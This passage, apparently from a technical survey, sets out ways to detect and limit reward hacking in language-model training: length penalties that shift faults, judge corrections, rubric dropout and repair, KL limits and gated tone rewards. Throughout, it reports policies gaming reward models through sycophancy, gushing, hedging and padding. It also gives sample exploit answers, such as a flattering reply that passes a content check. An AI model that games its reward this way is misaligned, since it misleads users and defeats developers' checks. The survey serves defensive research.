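**Preservation of content.** Before training, people can list the facts that a good answer to each prompt needs, then count how many the answers still include at each checkpoint. For the bus strike, this would show that the calm summary still omits the drivers' case. Counterfactual rewrites, which change the wording but keep the facts, can then show whether the judge rewards wording alone. To detect validation of the user, the developer can ask each question plainly and then with a false belief and some sadness added, much as Ibrahim and colleagues did, and compare what the answers assert. Results for different types of user should be kept separate, because the policy that Williams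 and colleagues trained behaved badly mainly with a vulnerable 2 percent of users.

If a judge from another model family disagrees with the training judge about an answer, that is a good reason to read the answer. Agreement is weak evidence that the answer is sound, because the same emotional wording often misleads different judges. The second judge should also assess some answers without the tone rubric, in case the rubric is flawed.

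Human readers should see a random sample of answers, the highest-scoring answers, and the answers judges disagree on, without knowing which checkpoint produced them. A random sample alone misses rare faults. If 2 percent of conversations contain a fault, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 13 percent of the time, rising to about 90 percent if only one conversation in 1,000 contains it.

The developer also has to be willing to delay a release because of the readers' doubts. OpenAI overruled such doubts about the GPT-4o update, and later committed to blocking launches over qualitative warning signs even when the measured results look good.

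## Changing the reward, and where the pressure goes next

When a policy has learned to gush or hedge, a developer can subtract points for that fault and train again, but the policy may then learn a different fault. This is because training still pushes it towards the highest score, and the new fault may be the next-easiest way to reach it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) name this problem and argue that the usual tests of a repaired reward can't detect it.

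### A length penalty that raised confidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO against a leading reward model. In some runs they also subtracted points for every token. The table compares runs without this penalty to runs with the strongest penalty, averaged over four runs each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
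| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and length would have called the penalty a success. In the runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which shows that the penalty caused the damage rather than reinforcement learning alone.

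Hedges take up words, so a charge for length discourages them, and most reward models already prefer answers without them. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how such a side effect arises. Suppose that features of the original policy's answers, such as length and confidence, follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If the developer subtracts $c$ points per unit of feature $i$, the average of another feature $j$ moves by

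$$-\frac{c\,\Sigma_{ij}}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Measure both features in standard deviations and let $c$ and $\lambda$ both be 0.5. Length then falls by 1. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3, confidence rises by 0.3, although nobody changed the reward for confidence.

### Telling a repair from a substitution

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed collection of answers. The side effect above depends on correlations in the answers of the policy they are about to train, and these may be quite different from the correlations in the test collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on that collection can distinguish a successful repair from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. In their proof, four starting policies share the same reward,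 repair and test results, but the repair succeeds with one of them and goes wrong in different ways with the others.

A tester can tell the outcomes apart by training one policy with the old reward and one with the new, then comparing their answers. The comparison has to cover true quality and every other unwanted feature.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
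|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

This proof is demanding because the tester needs a measure of true quality, which is hard to get for tone, and a complete list of unwanted features. A clean result rules out substitution only among the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two different starting policies. Best-of-n sampling can replace full training to save money. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had all the necessary evidence, and five lowered true quality in at least one setting.

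The experiment penalized length, so applying its result to tone is an inference. If a policy's calmer answers are also its vaguer ones, a penalty on emotional words will increase hedging. "This plan will fail" may become "there may be some risks to consider". A penalty on hedging could then turn "probably 1794" into "1794" without making the date any more certain.

Even a length penalty meant to reduce padded sympathy could backfire by favouring plain agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. However, the length-penalty runs showed no significant change in sycophancy.

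### Correcting the judge

The correction that Fein and colleagues used on hedging can be tried on any feature for which a developer can write contrasting examples, although it doesn't work on all of them. They average the reward model's final-layer activations over answers with the feature, subtract the average over answers without it, and scale the result to a direction $p$ of length 1. The reward model then scores each answer from the adjusted activations

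$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

where $h$ is the original activations and $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction completely. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

In an older reward model, removing the direction for length cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, they chose a correct answer 62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1 percent before the correction.

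Sycophancy was hard to correct. The reward models preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user between 24 and 63 percent of the time on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues did not test emotional tone or train policies with the corrected rewards. Emotion may be easier to remove than agreement, since Claude's activations contain a direction for each emotion. But if a judge's direction for warmth also carries information about whether an answer helps, removing it will make the judge worse.

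PRISM, the method in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, trains a new reward model to ignore superficial features. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o scores less tangible qualities such as sycophancy. Training penalizes the squared correlation between the reward and each measured feature. It also requires a larger score gap between paired answers with similar features, so the model has to learn what else makes one better.

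PRISM was evaluated on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style. An ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations were all close to zero. PRISM's accuracy was 71.0 percent, compared with 70.1 for the next-best model. Policies built with it, using best-of-8 sampling or DPO, also won more comparisons on a general chat test, but the evaluation reports only the length of their answers, not their tone. The main extra work was having GPT-4o score the training data.

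For tone, a correlation of zero may be the wrong goal. A reward model could reward warmth in answers about tax forms and penalise it in replies to the bereaved, and the two errors would cancel out in the overall correlation. A better test would measure the correlation separately for each kind of message.

Developers can also teach a model to be indifferent to tone by adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a superficial feature, with the winner chosen at random. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that in DPO a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, and has a larger effect the more the model prefers one. A small set of the most useful ties reduced reliance on superficial features about as much as a larger random set. An answer and its rewrite in another tone would make a natural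 tie if the rewrite is as good as the original, which might not be true of the angry maths answers in CALM.

### Coarser scores

A reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still do harm by scoring some good answers above others. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such models oversensitive. When the prompt asked for any winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model gave the answer Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Training on those scores with GRPO would push the model toward answering Djokovic.

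Their remedy is to score each answer several times, each time with a random 2 percent of the reward model's units switched off, and to use the spread of the scores to estimate their precision. They group answers whose scores probably differ by no more than a set amount and give every answer in a group the same reward. This made training about 15 percent slower.

One experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues comes close to a test of tone. They trained a reward model on pairs of answers. Of these pairs, 80 percent rewarded following instructions, and the other 20 percent rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" over emphatic ones such as "absolutely". A policy trained on the raw scores eventually hedged so much that it followed instructions less well. It answered a riddle with "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino". A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept following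 instructions. Clipping extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked when only 10 percent of the pairs rewarded hedging but failed badly at 20 percent.

With four existing reward models, grouping clearly improved the policy in 10 of 24 comparisons and never made it clearly worse. All these runs used the same policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Grouping helps only if tone has a weak effect on the judge's scores compared with quality, an assumption the researchers state explicitly in their theory. It would stop a slightly friendlier answer from beating an equally good one, but it wouldn't help the clear answer about the meal boxes if the judge scored the bland one two points higher.

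### Changing the rubric

A rubric stays the same throughout training, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random share of the criteria each time, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policies on separate tests. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

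| Training | Best score from stronger judge | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria credited wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medical, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and the training judge still gave much false credit. Leaving out 60 percent of the medical criteria was worse than leaving out none. The method requires no extra calls to the judge. Nearly all the results come from single runs, and none measures tone. Late in training, though, the dropout policies' output remained more varied than that of the other policies, which had settled into templates.

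A tone rubric may reward much the same thing several times. If three criteria reward respect, support and encouragement, dropping each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which would remove all three half the time. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. A developer should probably never drop the criteria for accuracy, because a step that scores only tone would reward the bland answer. Yang and colleagues mention protecting some criteria as a possible extension but did not test it.

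*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to repair a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. A second model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the answer fails, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only that the answer gave Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia met it.

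The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the unrepaired ones, and were hardly longer. Policies trained with them scored highest in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. They also did best when the evaluation controlled for length and formatting, and on a health benchmark's score for communication. These results are indirect signs of less exploitation, because the experiment did not track exploits during training or measure tone separately.

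The method requires several model calls per prompt, but only once. For the meal boxes, the attacking model might well write the bland answer, and the repair would add a criterion such as "states that the plan loses $20 per customer". But if the confirming model is also biased toward bland answers, it won't flag the failure and the rubric won't change.

### Limiting the optimization

Developers can also leave the reward alone and limit how far training moves the policy from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. In Viswanathan and colleagues' runs with raw scores, the penalty's effect depended on the reward model. Their policy scored 47.2 on a set of maths problems before training. Training with one reward model lowered this to 39.5 under a weak penalty, while a penalty five times as strong gave 48.5. With another reward model,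 the average score fell to about 20 under either penalty.

Early stopping can work as well as a better reward if the developer knows when to stop. In the medical runs above, the best scores with and without dropout were almost the same, so dropout mainly helps developers who train past the peak. Finding the peak took a judge that costs 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers used it only every 20 steps. For tone, even an expensive judge may reward the same style as the training judge, so people would have to read the answers at each checkpoint. If the chatbot was already polite, it may be best not to train it for tone at all.

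Ensembles combine the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble can correct an error only if some of its members don't make it. Ensembles are therefore unlikely to help much with tone, since different judges tend to be misled by the same emotional rewrites. Running several reward models also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Viswanathan and colleagues tried a substitute that takes less compute, averaging four noisy scores from a single reward model, and found no improvement in how it treated equally good answers.

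### Paying for tone only up to a point

The remedies so far still give a higher reward for more of the favoured tone. A developer could instead set a minimum standard for tone, which an answer either passes or fails. Another option, known as a gated reward, is to reward tone only when the content passes its own check.

The meal-box plan shows how the two designs differ. Suppose the policy adds a fourth, gushing answer: "What an inspiring plan! It does lose $20 on each customer, but someone with your vision will soon turn that around." Let the content check $C$ be 1 if the answer reveals the loss and 0 if not, and let $T$ be the tone score from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

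| Answer | $C$ | $T$ | Sum: $\frac{1}{2}C+\frac{1}{2}T$ | Gate: $C \times T$ | Gate with a minimum tone of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Clear and civil | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Gushing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bland | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, an answer that states the loss earns 0.5, plus another 0.5 if its tone reaches the minimum. The bland answer scores highest on tone alone, while the gushing one scores highest under both the sum and the simple gate. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the best policy would multiply the odds of the gushing answer over the clear one by 2.7 under the sum and by 7.4 under the gate. The minimum leaves those odds unchanged because the gushing and clear answers both earn full reward.

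The gate and the minimum help on different prompts. When a question is so hard that every sampled answer fails the content check, a summed reward makes the GRPO update depend entirely on tone. A gate gives every answer zero instead, so the policy learns nothing from the group. When every answer is correct, the gate no longer helps, but the minimum does because all the answers earn the same reward once they are polite enough.

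Each design also has a drawback. Under a gate, a rude wrong answer earns the same reward as a polite wrong one, so the policy doesn't learn politeness from questions it can't answer. A minimum set in the wrong place discards information. When Viswanathan and colleagues split the answers to each prompt into two classes at the median score, the share of good answers that one reward model scored clearly above bad ones fell from 99 to 68 percent.

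Related designs have been used in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a reward that added points for desirable behaviour to points for correct answers. By step 1,302, the total reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights would only have moved the exploit, and instead makes the behavioural points depend on a correct answer.

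*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a second model, the auditor, as the gate. Among answers with very high scores, the original reward barely separated genuine answers from exploits. After gating, genuine answers kept 78 to 82 percent of their reward and exploits only 5 to 7 percent. The tests covered sycophancy, length and cheating on code. A moderately strict gate worked best for sycophancy and length, and stricter gates began to suppress genuine answers too.

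*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum instead of a minimum. The method reconstructs the reward that a trained model seems to follow and identifies the parts that are unusually large in known exploits. One repair retrains the model while holding those parts below a limit, typically 10 to 20 percent of their former level. The penalty grows when the model exceeds the limit and shrinks when it doesn't. The repairs were tested on excessive length, needless refusals and an artificial case, and the models' other abilities stayed within 3 percent of the original. The same approach could cap gushing without punishing ordinary warmth, but it needs examples of the exploit first.

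A model can then learn to exploit the content check. The gushing answer passes it by mentioning the $20 loss, and its tone is well above the minimum, so it earns full reward. The user may still believe that vision will make up the difference.
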